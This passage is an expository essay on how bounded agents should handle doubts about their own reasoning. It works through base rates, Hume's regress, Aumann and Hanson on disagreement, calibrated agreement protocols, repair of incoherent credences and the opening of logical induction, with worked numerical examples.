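As c falls, p moves towards b, which need not be 1/2. Even Aisha's 50 per cent reliability may not justify a credence of 1/2. Suppose that 190 of every 200 planes that set out with her fuel load have enough, and that pilots in thin air are right half the time whichever answer is true. Then 95 of the 190 pilots with enough fuel conclude that they have enough, as do 5 of the 10 without enough, so 95 of the 100 pilots who reach Aisha's conclusion are right. Her calculation carries no information, so her credence should be the base rate of 0.95. Perhaps she should still turn back, given a 5 per cent chance of ditching in the ocean. The Stanford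 Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Yoaav Isaacs (2021) with the general point that estimates of one's reliability must take base rates into account.

An agent that doubts its reasoning should therefore assign each answer a probability of 1/2 when that reasoning is no better than chance, the question has two possible answers, and nothing else the agent knows favours either. If it was calculating a remote digit of pi instead, it should fall back to 0.1 for each possible digit.

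The value of b also depends on how the argument could have failed. A proof with a gap may still have a true conclusion, and if the agent mostly makes small slips, b should be above the base rate. If the conclusion is very specific, such as the exact total of a thousand numbers, b is close to 0, because an error in the addition could have produced any of many totals.

The value of c also differs from the agent's reliability, because guesses are sometimes right. An agent that answers 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly might reason soundly in only 20 per cent of cases and guess in the rest, getting half of those guesses right. If it set c to 0.6, with q at 1 and b at 0.5, its credence would be 0.8, well above the 0.6 it would get by setting c to 0.2.

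The formula also limits how much an argument can change the agent's probability. With c at 0.9 and b at 0.5, p cannot exceed 0.95, however strongly the argument supports the claim. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.01 to p, whereas checking the argument until c reaches 0.99, with q still at 0.99, raises p to 0.985. An agent with a little computing time left should usually use it to look for errors. The post recommends recording q and c separately and combining them only when a decision needs a number, which also helps the agent avoid discounting the same argument twice.

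### Hume's regress

The agent has to estimate c with the same fallible reasoning. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that if people relied on reason alone, such doubts would destroy every belief. Someone who has done a long sum must allow for the chance of a slip, so certainty gives way to probability. But the estimate of that chance may also be wrong, which calls for a second correction, then a third, without end. Hume concluded that nothing would remain of the original belief, however small each reduction. He thought custom and human nature keep people from reaching this state. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) report that Savage raised a similar regress, and they reject the objection in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*.

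Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, find a gap in the argument. They imagine Maurice, who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. He judges that this total has at least a 3/4 chance of being right, then that this judgement has at least a 3/4 chance of being right, and so on. On the usual reading, Hume multiplies the probabilities from each level, and an endless product of numbers below 1 normally shrinks to 0. But this leaves out the chance that the total is right even though Maurice's judgement of his own ability is wrong. For example, he may be worse at adding than he thinks but have made two slips that cancelled out.

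To include this chance, let p be the credence in a claim and p′ the credence in the judgement one level up. Let α be the credence that the claim should have if that judgement is right, and β the credence it should have if the judgement is wrong. Then:

p = αp′ + β(1 − p′) = β + (α − β)p′

If α and β are the same at every level, repeatedly substituting the formula into itself gives the series β + β(α − β) + β(α − β)² + …, which sums to β/(1 − α + β). In the table, each chain starts with certainty at the highest level.

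| Levels of doubt | α = 0.9, β = 0.5 | α = 0.99, β = 0.04 | α = 0.99, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.860 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.366 |
| No end | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0 |

With α at 0.99 and β at 0.04, the credence converges to 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. With α below 1, it falls to 0 only if β is 0, which means that a mistake one level up would make the claim certainly false. More doubt can even raise a credence. In another of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, α is 0.8, β is 0.3 and the chain starts from 0.5. The credence is 0.55 after one level and climbs towards 0.6 as levels are added. They conclude that the effect of each further level of doubt shrinks to nothing, but the belief does not.

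Their reply assumes that the agent can rely on α and β at every level. The values can differ between levels, but Hume could ask how the agent knows them. This matters because the limit is very sensitive to β when α is close to 1. With α at 0.99, changing β from 0.04 to 0.01 lowers the limit from 0.8 to 0.5, and a β of 0.001 lowers it to 0.09. The reply also excludes chains in which α approaches 1 so quickly that distant doubts keep their influence. Even a definite limit doesn't show that the endless chain supports the belief. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that there is no reason to regard Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples as beliefs justified in this way.

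What Hume meant by "nothing" is also somewhat uncertain. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, argues that 0 on Hume's scale means indifference, or 1/2 on the modern scale. If so, showing that the limit is above 0 on the modern scale does not refute him. The formula gives a limit of exactly 1/2 when β equals 1 − α, as when a yes-or-no message passes down a line of people who each have the same small chance of reversing it. Maurice's case is different, because underestimating his chance of a slip does not reverse his answer.

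Millican's main objection is that no one is ever rationally obliged to continue the regress. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a mistake would cost $1,000. If your record shows that you get such equations right 95 per cent of the time, insurance against a mistake is worth $50. Checking the record again may be worthwhile, and if the true figure is 97 per cent, the insurance is worth only $30. To correct your estimate at the next level, you would need a record of how accurate your past estimates of your own reliability have been, and you probably have very few cases. At the level above that, you almost certainly have none, so you have nothing to base a correction on.

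A further check does not have to lower the credence either. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that a second judgement in favour of the first should strengthen it. In the mixture formula, doubt about c makes no difference if it leaves the expected value of c unchanged. Suppose c is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, with q at 0.99 and b at 0.5. The resulting credences, 0.892 and 0.99, average 0.941, the same as if c were known to be 0.9. The agent should therefore make another correction only if it has evidence that its estimate of c is wrong in a particular direction.

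This doesn't help with a drug that impairs every kind of reasoning, including reasoning about one's own reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz know of no satisfactory answer for such cases, and suggest that rationality may not require any definite response. Some philosophers exempt the rule for handling self-doubt from doubt, while David Christensen holds that one should follow the rule even while doubting it. If an agent can foresee the impairment, it can take the more practical step of choosing the correction while its reasoning is still sound. Before take-off, Aisha could write on a card that above a certain altitude she should ignore her own fuel calculations and go by the base rate, so that in thin air she would only have to read the card.

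## Disagreement as evidence of computational error

An agent with no record of its own errors can find some evidence of them when another agent reaches a different answer. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents who start from the same prior must have equal credence in a claim if their credences are common knowledge. This means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

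Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away and estimate its age. They exchange estimates until neither changes. Suppose John ends at six years and Mary at three. Imagine a John who knows only that he and Mary are in one of the situations where they openly hold these final estimates. In every such situation John has a good reason to say six, so this John also says six. A Mary who knows only this says three. But these two have the same information and the same prior, so they should give the same answer, and the disagreement is impossible.

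The proof assumes that both witnesses reason perfectly. Bounded agents can disagree because one of them has miscalculated. When they disagree about a logical claim, such as the value of a digit of pi, at least one of them has made an error, because two perfect Bayesians would both be certain of the right digit.

### Agents who know that they make errors

Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, extends Aumann's result to agents who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but cannot do all the calculations. An earlier version, in Hanson's thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, defines the terms:

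- The exact estimate of a quantity is the expected value that a perfect Bayesian would calculate from the agent's information.
- The agent's estimate is the number it actually settles for.
- The error is the agent's estimate minus the exact estimate.
- The average error is the mean of the error over a set of possible situations, weighted by the common prior.

The agents may use almost any method of calculation, and their errors may vary from one situation to the next. Hanson requires only that the agents meet a few easy conditions. Each agent must estimate that its own average error is about zero. This is reasonable, because an agent that thought its estimates were two years too high on average could improve them by subtracting two years. At least one agent must also notice what the disagreement implies about the two average errors, and both must roughly agree that these conditions hold.

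The implication is easiest to derive when the agents can always tell that they openly disagree. The derivation starts with all the situations in which John and Mary openly disagree and John's estimate is at least three years above Mary's.

1. Averaged over these situations, John's estimate is at least three years above Mary's.
2. Each estimate is the sum of an exact estimate and an error.
3. Exact estimates are right on average over any set of situations that the agent can recognize. John's exact estimates therefore have the same average as Mary's, namely the average age of the car.
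4. The exact estimates cancel, which leaves the errors:

John's average error − Mary's average error ≥ 3 years

If John thinks his own average error is zero, he must think that Mary's estimates are at least three years too low on average. Mary thinks her own average error is zero, so she must think that John's estimates are at least three years too high on average. They therefore also disagree by at least three years about John's average error. Hanson's full theorem still holds when every condition is met only approximately, but the guaranteed gap is smaller.

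The average error is the same number in every situation, however well John saw the car, so nothing that either witness saw can explain their disagreement about it. Hanson compares this to two people who agree on the size of a gold coin and the price of gold but use different approximations of pi. If one used 3.14 and the other 22/7, their values for a coin worth about $1,000 would differ by about 90 cents, and learning more about the coin would not remove the difference. He concludes that lasting disagreement comes from different priors, different calculations or neglecting the easy checks, but not from private information alone.

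### Whose error is larger

The exact estimate for a logical claim is its truth value, 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.9 that a number is prime and another has 0.3. Their errors are −0.1 and −0.7 if the number is prime, and 0.9 and 0.3 if it is not. At least one agent is therefore off by 0.7 or more, and both know this without testing whether the number is prime. But the gap between their errors is 0.6 in both cases, so they cannot tell from the disagreement who is further off.

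When people disagree, they usually assume the other person made the error. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

An agent with no reason to favour either credence should take the average. A credence of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.16 if the number is prime and 0.36 if it is not. Choosing one of the two original credences at random gives expected scores of 0.25 and 0.45. Averaging improves the expected score by 0.09 in both cases, the square of half the gap between the credences. Cowen and Hanson give a similar reason for listening even to people who have no extra information. An opinion depends partly on a person's recent thoughts and chosen assumptions, and someone who doesn't know which frame of mind is most reliable should average over several.

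Equal weights are a mistake if one agent is known to be more reliable. Suppose John's errors are typically about one year and Mary's about two, and that these errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, so John's estimate gets four times the weight of Mary's. If John's first impression was six years and Mary's was three, the weighted average is 5.4 years. John and Mary could agree on those weights if they knew who had the better eyesight, but they cannot work them out from the disagreement alone.

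Predictable disagreement is a sign that one person is ignoring the other's opinion. If Mary says three years, she should not be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below three, because a rational John would already have taken her estimate into account. In practice, she can usually predict that his will stay above three. Cowen and Hanson report that people make such predictions successfully both in laboratory experiments and in ordinary life.

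### Agreement between calibrated agents

A record of past disagreements can show whose error is larger. Suppose the first agent looks up 100 earlier numbers that it gave a 0.9 probability of being prime and the other agent gave 0.3, and finds that 40 were prime. Its credence that the next such number is prime should be 0.4, which is much closer to the other agent's judgement than to its own. If 80 had been prime, its own judgement would have been much closer. This is ordinary calibration, except that past cases are grouped by both agents' probabilities instead of one agent's.

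Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, build a method of reaching agreement on this idea. They imagine a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about each patient. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the method works like this:

1. The model states a probability that the patient has the disease.
2. The doctor replies with a probability, the model replies to that, and so on.
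3. They stop when two successive probabilities differ by no more than a chosen amount, ε.
4. Both learn the true diagnosis and move on to the next patient.

Each party only has to meet a condition called conversation calibration, and neither has to be a Bayesian. For example, among all the cases in which, at a given round, the doctor's estimate was 0.3 and the model's next estimate was 0.5, half of the patients must have the disease. For every other pair of estimates, the fraction of patients with the disease must likewise match the model's estimate, and the doctor's replies to the model must meet the same condition.

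This condition forces the conversation to end. In the cases just described, the doctor's 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.29 and the model's 0.5 has one of 0.25. The reply lowers the error by 0.04, the square of the gap between the two numbers. While a conversation continues, the gap is larger than ε, so each round lowers the average error in the open cases by more than ε². The error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0. If a share δ of the cases are still open after K rounds, the total reduction is at least Kδε², so K can be at most:

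1/(ε²δ)

For agreement to within 0.1 in 90 per cent of cases, this bound allows up to 1,000 rounds, which is feasible for two programs but not for a doctor. Collina and colleagues also prove a bound of 1/(εδ) for a version in which the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, where ε is the most that either party expects to lose by taking the other's recommendation. The same settings then allow up to 100 rounds. In both versions, the final answers are better than either party's first ones, and longer conversations improve them more.

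Aaronson had already shown in *The Complexity of Agreement* that perfect Bayesians can agree after about 1/ε² messages. He also showed how limited agents could imitate them, but the time this takes grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1. Conversation calibration takes much less computation because it involves only the latest two predictions, not everything said before. Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure for adding it to any predictive model. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, so it is a weaker requirement than Bayesian rationality.

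The guarantee applies to a long series of cases whose outcomes both parties learn, so it doesn't cover conjectures that nobody can settle. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is right, because the same run of successes can mislead both agents. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, which could lead both agents to expect another prime at n = 40, where the value is 41².

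### Priors with an arbitrary origin

Hanson's theorem assumes a common prior, so two agents could defend their disagreement by saying they started from different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that this defence commits them to strange beliefs about where their priors came from. If you learned that experimenters had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would probably think it irrational to keep the belief. He asks whether it is any more rational to keep a prior that came from a genetic lottery.

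To state the argument formally, Hanson imagines each agent before it had a prior. This earlier self has a "pre-prior", q, which covers both events in the world and the priors that nature might hand out. Let p₁ to pₙ be the priors that the n agents receive. Agent i is "pre-rational" if, for every event E:

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

When the earlier self learns which priors everyone received, its credence in E should equal the agent's own prior credence in E.

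Suppose a gene for optimism gives you a credence of 0.7 in some event, while your sister, who lacks the gene, has a credence of 0.4. You accept that inheritance is random, so you think the event would be just as likely if you and your sister had swapped priors. But pre-rationality requires your earlier self to give the event 0.7 in the actual case and 0.4 in the swapped case. You therefore cannot combine being pre-rational with both accepting that inheritance is random and keeping a different prior from your sister's. To keep your prior and remain pre-rational, you would have to believe that you tend to inherit optimism when it is justified, and that your sister's prior is informative only to the extent that it varies with yours.

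The LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Wei Dai's objection to Hanson's condition. In Dai's example, a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The toss provides no evidence about other coins, so the robot has no good reason to satisfy the condition. The post accepts that the robot's beliefs are flawed even though they break no law of probability, but agrees with Dai that the condition gives the robot no procedure for repairing them. Hanson replied that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask, and that he was only adding one constraint to those already known.

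In the discussion below the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky is credited with the more general objection that finding a bias in the process that produced your prior is not enough reason to give the prior up, because no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps. This objection is correct but limited. A process that makes everyone overestimate the danger of snakes may still make them more afraid of the dangerous ones, and an agent that discarded its fears would lose that information. The optimism gene has a different flaw, because which sibling inherits it is unrelated to the truth.

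In one example from the debate, each person rolls a six-sided die at birth for every proposition and divides the result by ten to get a prior credence. The possible credences run from 0.1 to 0.6, with an average of 0.35. A sceptic might say that 0.35 is as arbitrary as any single roll, so there is no point in switching to it.

But switching does help, because the rolls add noise. Their variance is 35/1200, or about 0.029. If they carry no information about which propositions are true, replacing every roll by 0.35 lowers the expected Brier score by exactly that amount, whatever share of the propositions is true:

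| Share of propositions that are true | Keep the roll | Use 0.35 | Use 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.250 |
| 35% | 0.257 | 0.228 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.250 |

The improvement does not require moving to 1/2, which scores better than 0.35 only if more than 42.5 per cent of the propositions are true. Averaging the two possible priors for Dai's robot gives 1/2 only because the programmer chose values on either side of it.

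If the rolls carry information, the advice can reverse. Suppose that 10 per cent of the propositions rated 0.1 are true, 20 per cent of those rated 0.2, and so on. Replacing the rolls by 0.35 would then raise the expected score by 0.029. Keeping the rolls and replacing them give the same expected score when the share of true propositions rises by 5 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in credence. An agent can find the average of 0.35 without consulting anyone, by averaging its credences over many propositions. But it has to check whether some of the propositions are true to learn whether its rolls carry information, or whether 0.35 is too high or too low.

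## Repairing inconsistent credences

An agent can detect some of its errors without a track record or a second opinion, because its own credences conflict. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 in a claim A and 0.4 in not-A. The two should sum to 1, so at least one of them is wrong. To repair such credences, the agent replaces them with a coherent set, usually the one nearest to the original.

### The nearest coherent credences

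When an agent's credences in a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, it finds the nearest coherent pair by subtracting half the excess from each. Here the excess is 0.2, so the agent lowers its credences from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. The table compares this repair with two other changes that also make the agent coherent.

| Credences in A and not-A | Total Brier score if A is true | Total Brier score if A is false |
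|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 (original) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (nearest) | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (uniform) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (only the second changed) | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Moving to the nearest consistent pair of credences improves the agent's score, lowering it by 0.02 whether A is true or false. Moving to uniform credences raises the score by 0.30 if A is true and lowers it by 0.50 if A is false. On average, this beats the repair only if fewer than 60 per cent of claims like A are true. The agent can make the repair without a record of how often such claims are true, but it needs one to know whether uniform credences would do better.

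The guarantee comes from Pythagoras' theorem. The agent's credences in A and not-A are the coordinates of a point. The truth is at (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if A is false, and the coherent pairs form the straight line between these points. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the truth. The shortest path from (0.8, 0.4) to the line meets it at a right angle, at (0.7, 0.3). The squared distance from (0.8, 0.4) to either end of the line is therefore the squared distance to (0.7, 0.3) plus the squared distance from there to the end. Repair removes the first part, which is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

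A partial repair also helps. Credences of 0.75 and 0.35 are still incoherent, but they score 0.015 better than the original pair whether A is true or false. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in A between about 0.684 and 0.707 are certain to score better than the original.

### Repair with limited logic

If the agent had to respect all of logic, the nearest coherent credence in any theorem would be 1, and an agent without a proof could not find it. According to Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel holds that a student who gives an unfamiliar tautology a credence of 0.5 is reasoning well, although the evidence supports 1, while a student who jumps to 1 has no good basis for that credence. Jackson doubts that everyone's evidence supports every tautology to degree 1, since this would mean that people might be unable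 to work out what their evidence supports, even with unlimited time.

A bounded agent can avoid the problem by repairing its credences using only the logical connections it has already worked out. The guarantee still holds, because the true answers fit every correct connection. For example, suppose the agent with a credence of 0.6 that 221 is prime and 0.5 that 13 × 17 is 221 sees that these cannot both be true. The nearest repair lowers both credences by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45. Since 13 × 17 is in fact 221, the total score falls from 0.61 to 0.605. The agent still leans towards the wrong answer, and this gain is tiny compared with what it would get from doing the multiplication.

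The connection has to be correct. If the agent wrongly thinks that two claims exclude each other when both are true, the same repair worsens its score from 0.41 to 0.505.

A correct proof could make the maximum-entropy robot's credences less accurate, and nearest repair also avoids this defect. In the robot's example, exactly one of three claims is true. An agent that starts with credence 1/2 in each and uses nearest repair keeps those credences through the first three proofs, because they are still coherent with what it has proved. After the fourth proof it moves to 1/3 in each, and its score drops from 0.75 to 0.67. In general, no correct proof can raise the total score of an agent that uses nearest repair.

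Finding the nearest coherent set is at least as hard as checking whether the credences are coherent, so an agent with thousands of credences may be unable to do it. But the agent can repair a few credences at a time. Each repair lowers that group's score and doesn't change the other credences, so the total score improves.

Repairing inconsistencies does not correct credences that are wrong but consistent with each other. An agent that assigns 0.9 to "prime" and 0.1 to "not prime" is coherent even if only 30 per cent of the numbers it rates this way are prime, so it needs recalibration.

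### When fixing one credence makes things worse

Repairing only one of the two credences can make the agent less accurate, as the last row of the first table shows. Lowering the credence in not-A from 0.4 to 0.2 makes the agent coherent, but if A is false, its score rises from 1.00 to 1.28 because it changed the more accurate credence to match the less accurate one.

This can also make credences worse on average. Suppose 60 per cent of claims like A are true, but the agent cannot lower its credence of 0.8 in A. Its credence of 0.4 in not-A is then exactly right, with an average Brier score of 0.24. If it cuts that credence to 0.2 to be consistent, the average score worsens to 0.28.

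Economists know this kind of problem from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If an obstacle prevents one of the conditions for an ideal solution from being met, the best remaining option may violate the other conditions too. This happens when the best value of one quantity depends on the values of the rest.

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, applies the theorem to credences with the example of Anna, who knows that A and B are independent and that the objective probability of both being true is 0.5. Her credences in A and B should therefore multiply to 0.5, and her credences in B and not-B should sum to 1. Daoust adds her squared deviations from these two targets and limits the combinations of credences she can hold. Anna can still meet both targets exactly within that limit, with credences of about 0.772 in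 A, 0.648 in B and 0.352 in not-B.

Daoust then adds an obstacle that rules out one of the two equations characterizing this ideal solution. The agent's best remaining credences are about 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, which violate the other equation as well. Her credences in B and not-B now sum to only 0.936, but satisfying the other equation would leave her further from the targets overall.

Daoust chose these limits for illustration, so the example shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common. When an agent cannot satisfy all the ideal relations, satisfying as many as possible may be a mistake. An agent that can adjust all the credences in a group can still safely move them to the nearest coherent set.

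Staffel (2017), in *Should I pretend I'm perfect?*, asks the related question of whether non-ideal agents should form new credences the way ideal agents do. She concludes that non-ideal agents do not always get the best results by following the ideal rules.

### Approximate coherence

Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, points out that the standard theory only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent. Staffel's later book argues that getting closer to coherence is worthwhile even when complete repair is out of reach, because every improvement brings some benefit, as in learning a language.

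Staffel and Glauber De Bona have defended this view with arguments about accuracy and betting. The accuracy argument is that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences improves the agent's score at every step, whichever propositions are true. The betting argument, developed further in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021), relies on measuring incoherence by the largest loss an opponent can guarantee when no single bet has a stake above $1. This loss, in dollars, equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. For example, an agent with credences of 0.8 in A and 0.4 in not-A pays $1.20 for two bets that return $1 between them. It loses 20 cents, and must change its credences by at least 0.2 in total to become coherent.

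The two arguments do not always favour the same repair. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2, or to 0.6 and 0.4, takes the same total change of 0.2 as moving to 0.7 and 0.3, so all three repairs are equal on the betting measure. Only the move to 0.7 and 0.3 is sure to improve accuracy. Reducing incoherence does not always improve accuracy either, since the uniform pair is coherent but scores worse than the original pair if A is true.

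De Bona and Staffel use the betting measure to extend Bayesian updating to incoherent agents. In their example, Jane and Clara have these credences:

- 0.4 in "A and B"
- 0.4 in "B without A"
- 0.9 in B
- 0.1 in not-B

The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.1, so an opponent can guarantee a profit of 10 cents. Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A if she learns that B is true, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Both plans are coherent, but Clara's fits her current credences badly. Jane's plan leaves her guaranteed loss at 10 cents, while an opponent who knows Clara's plan can raise hers to 23 cents by placing one more bet after she learns B.

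They call a plan that adds nothing to the guaranteed loss "tolerant conditionalization". To make one, the agent finds a nearest coherent set of credences and updates it in the usual Bayesian way, which leaves the agent's credences coherent. Jane and Clara could assign the missing 0.1 to either way of B being true, or split it, so any credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9 would be allowed. If the agent learns nothing new, it just moves to a nearest coherent set.

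The method also shows how an ideal rule can mislead a non-ideal agent. In a second version of the example, the credence in not-B is 0.2 and the others are unchanged. A coherent agent's credence in A given B equals its credence in "A and B" divided by its credence in B, which here gives 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. But in the nearest coherent credences, the credence in B falls to 0.8, the sum of the credences in its two parts, so the same division gives 0.5. Adopting 0.44 raises the agent's guaranteed loss from 10 cents to 14.4 cents, while breaking the rule and adopting 0.5 leaves it at 10 cents.

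De Bona and Staffel offer tolerant conditionalization as a standard for judging updates, and do not claim that people could follow it directly. Jackson regrets that Staffel's book also gives imperfect thinkers no advice on how to change their credences. But a bounded agent can apply tolerant conditionalization to a handful of claims. De Bona and Staffel make an important exception for an agent that has found the source of its inconsistency. That agent should correct the mistake, even if the result is further from its original credences.

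### The objection from luck

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects that a ranking of agents by incoherence can depend on chance. In his example, two agents spread their credence over the possible biases of a coin, where θ is the probability of tails. The first agent's credences follow the curve 1/(1 − θ) and the second's follow 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The area under each curve should be 1. After a toss, each agent multiplies its credence in each bias by the probability of the result given that bias.

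| | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | Infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

The first agent is much less coherent than the second before the toss and after tails, but after heads only the first is perfectly coherent. Both agents handled the result in the same way, so Babic thinks the result should not change our view of which is more rational.

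The reversal depends on leaving out the last step of Bayes' rule, which rescales the credences so that they total 1. Without that step, even a coherent agent with uniform credences over θ becomes incoherent, with credences that total 1/2 after one toss. Babic leaves the step out because it would remove any finite excess at the first update. In his view, the degree of incoherence would then not matter, only whether the credences can be rescaled at all. He also thinks requiring agents to rescale before they update would be too restrictive, since statisticians often start from curves with an infinite total.

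De Bona and Staffel keep the goal of approximate coherence and change the updating rule instead. Agents that follow their rule become coherent whatever they learn, so luck cannot reverse the ranking. Their method applies to finite lists of claims and does not help Babic's first agent, whose credences have an infinite total and no nearest coherent replacement. This gap matters for statistics, but a bounded agent with a finite list of credences can't have an infinite total. Babic objects to the accuracy argument for approximate coherence but finds the betting argument compelling.

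### Rates of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer measuring violations of the axioms to weakening the axioms. They divide the guaranteed loss by the amount at risk. The agent with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 loses 20 cents of the $1.20 it pays, a rate of 1/6. Its opponent risks 80 cents to win those 20, a rate of 1/4. A neutral version divides the loss by the size of the stakes. For a single mathematical claim, the neutral rate is the distance between the credence and the truth value. If the digit is 7, a credence of 0.1 has a rate of 0.1 when the claim is "the digit is 3" and 0.9 when it is "the digit is 7".

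An agent cannot calculate its rate of loss for a digit it does not know. But the theory shows how to reason from incoherent credences without making them worse. Suppose an agent gives credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three answers, exactly one of which is right, and must then assign a credence to "the first or the second". Adding the first two credences gives 0.9, while subtracting the third from 1 gives 0.7. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the agent can choose any value from 0.7 to 0.9 without increasing its rate of loss.

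They also show that an agent in this setting can use the usual formula for conditional credences without increasing its rate of loss. If it supposes that the second answer is wrong, for example, it can give the third 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.375. This is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's example, where the formula went wrong because the agent divided by a credence in B that did not match the sum of its credences in B's parts. Dividing by that sum gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which is the value De Bona and Staffel recommend. An incoherent agent should therefore calculate its conditional credences from its credences in the separate possibilities, not from its credence in the group as a whole.

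Seidenfeld and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to learn from computation. In their example, a square with its corners on a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area, about 0.6366. An agent that cannot calculate π picks random points in the circle and counts how many land in the square. It starts by spreading its credence evenly over all values of the fraction from 0 to 1, which is incoherent because 2/π is a fixed number. As it updates on the points, its credence almost certainly concentrates on the right value, and its rate of incoherence falls towards 0.

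With 10^16 points, the agent can be more than 99.9 per cent confident that the sixth decimal digit of π is 2. Each further digit takes about a hundred times as many points, so the method is useless for Savage's remote digit. It is more promising for problems where a quick random test gives useful partial information.

### Treating one's own judgements as measurements

Splitting the excess equally makes sense if the agent has no idea which credence is wrong. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979), Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown treat stated credences as measurements with errors. One version assumes that the agent has underlying coherent credences, which its stated ones report imperfectly. In another, an observer with a view about how such judgements go wrong uses the stated credences as evidence, and an agent can do the same with its own.

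A credence of 0.4 in not-A implies 0.6 in A, so the agent has two measurements of the same quantity, its direct credence of 0.8 and the implied 0.6. If their errors are independent, unbiased and equally large on average, the best estimate is the average, 0.7, which is also the nearest repair. Suppose instead that the agent's direct judgements have a typical error of 0.1 and its judgements of negations have a typical error of 0.2. As with John's and Mary's estimates of the car's age, the judgement with half the error gets four times the weight, so the best estimate is 0.76.

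| Method | Credences in A and not-A | Average total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both judgements | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.050 |
| Move to the nearest coherent pair | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.025 |
| Keep the better judgement and derive the other | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Weight by reliability | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.016 |

Because the agent now knows which judgement is noisier, changing only that credence is better on average than the nearest repair. But it no longer guarantees an improvement over the original pair. If A is false, credences of 0.76 and 0.24 score about 1.16, which is worse than the original 1.00.

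Knowledge of bias can change the answer more. If the agent knows from its record that it overrates negations by 0.2 and judges direct claims correctly, it should lower the 0.4 to 0.2 and keep the 0.8. If it instead overrates direct claims by 0.2 and judges negations correctly, it should lower the 0.8 to 0.6 and keep the 0.4. The sum is 1.2 in both cases, so the agent cannot locate the bias from the inconsistency alone. It should correct any known bias first, then reconcile any remaining inconsistency. The judgements also have to be partly independent, because two judgements based on the same misreading of a number can agree and still be wrong.

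Experiments on human forecasts suggest that repair is useful, especially when combined with averaging. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people for extra probabilities related to the event of interest. They used these to make each person's forecasts coherent, and gave more weight in the average to people whose original answers were more coherent. Across two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30 per cent over a plain average. Part of the gain came from using incoherence to identify weaker forecasters, which a single agent repairing its own credences cannot do.

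Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave intelligence analysts a problem with several competing hypotheses. Some had just trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a structured method that intelligence agencies recommend, and used it on the problem. The others used no particular method and were slightly more accurate and more coherent. Making each analyst's probabilities sum to 1 and then averaging across analysts cut the mean absolute error by 61 per cent. Averaging reduces noise even without this repair, so a lone agent should expect a smaller improvement unless it can make several independent judgements.

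## Logical induction: a market that removes exploitable errors

An agent can repair only the conflicts it notices among its credences and recalibrate only for biases that show up in its record. Logical induction is a single standard that covers both kinds of error. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced it in their 2016 paper *Logical Induction*, along with an algorithm that meets it.

Avoiding every sure loss would require logical omniscience, so logical induction rules out only losses that an opponent with limited computing power could inflict repeatedly.

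### Credences as prices

Each sentence of arithmetic can be assigned a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in the sentence is the price at which it trades the share. If its credence is 0.5, anyone may buy shares from the agent or sell shares to it for 50 cents each.

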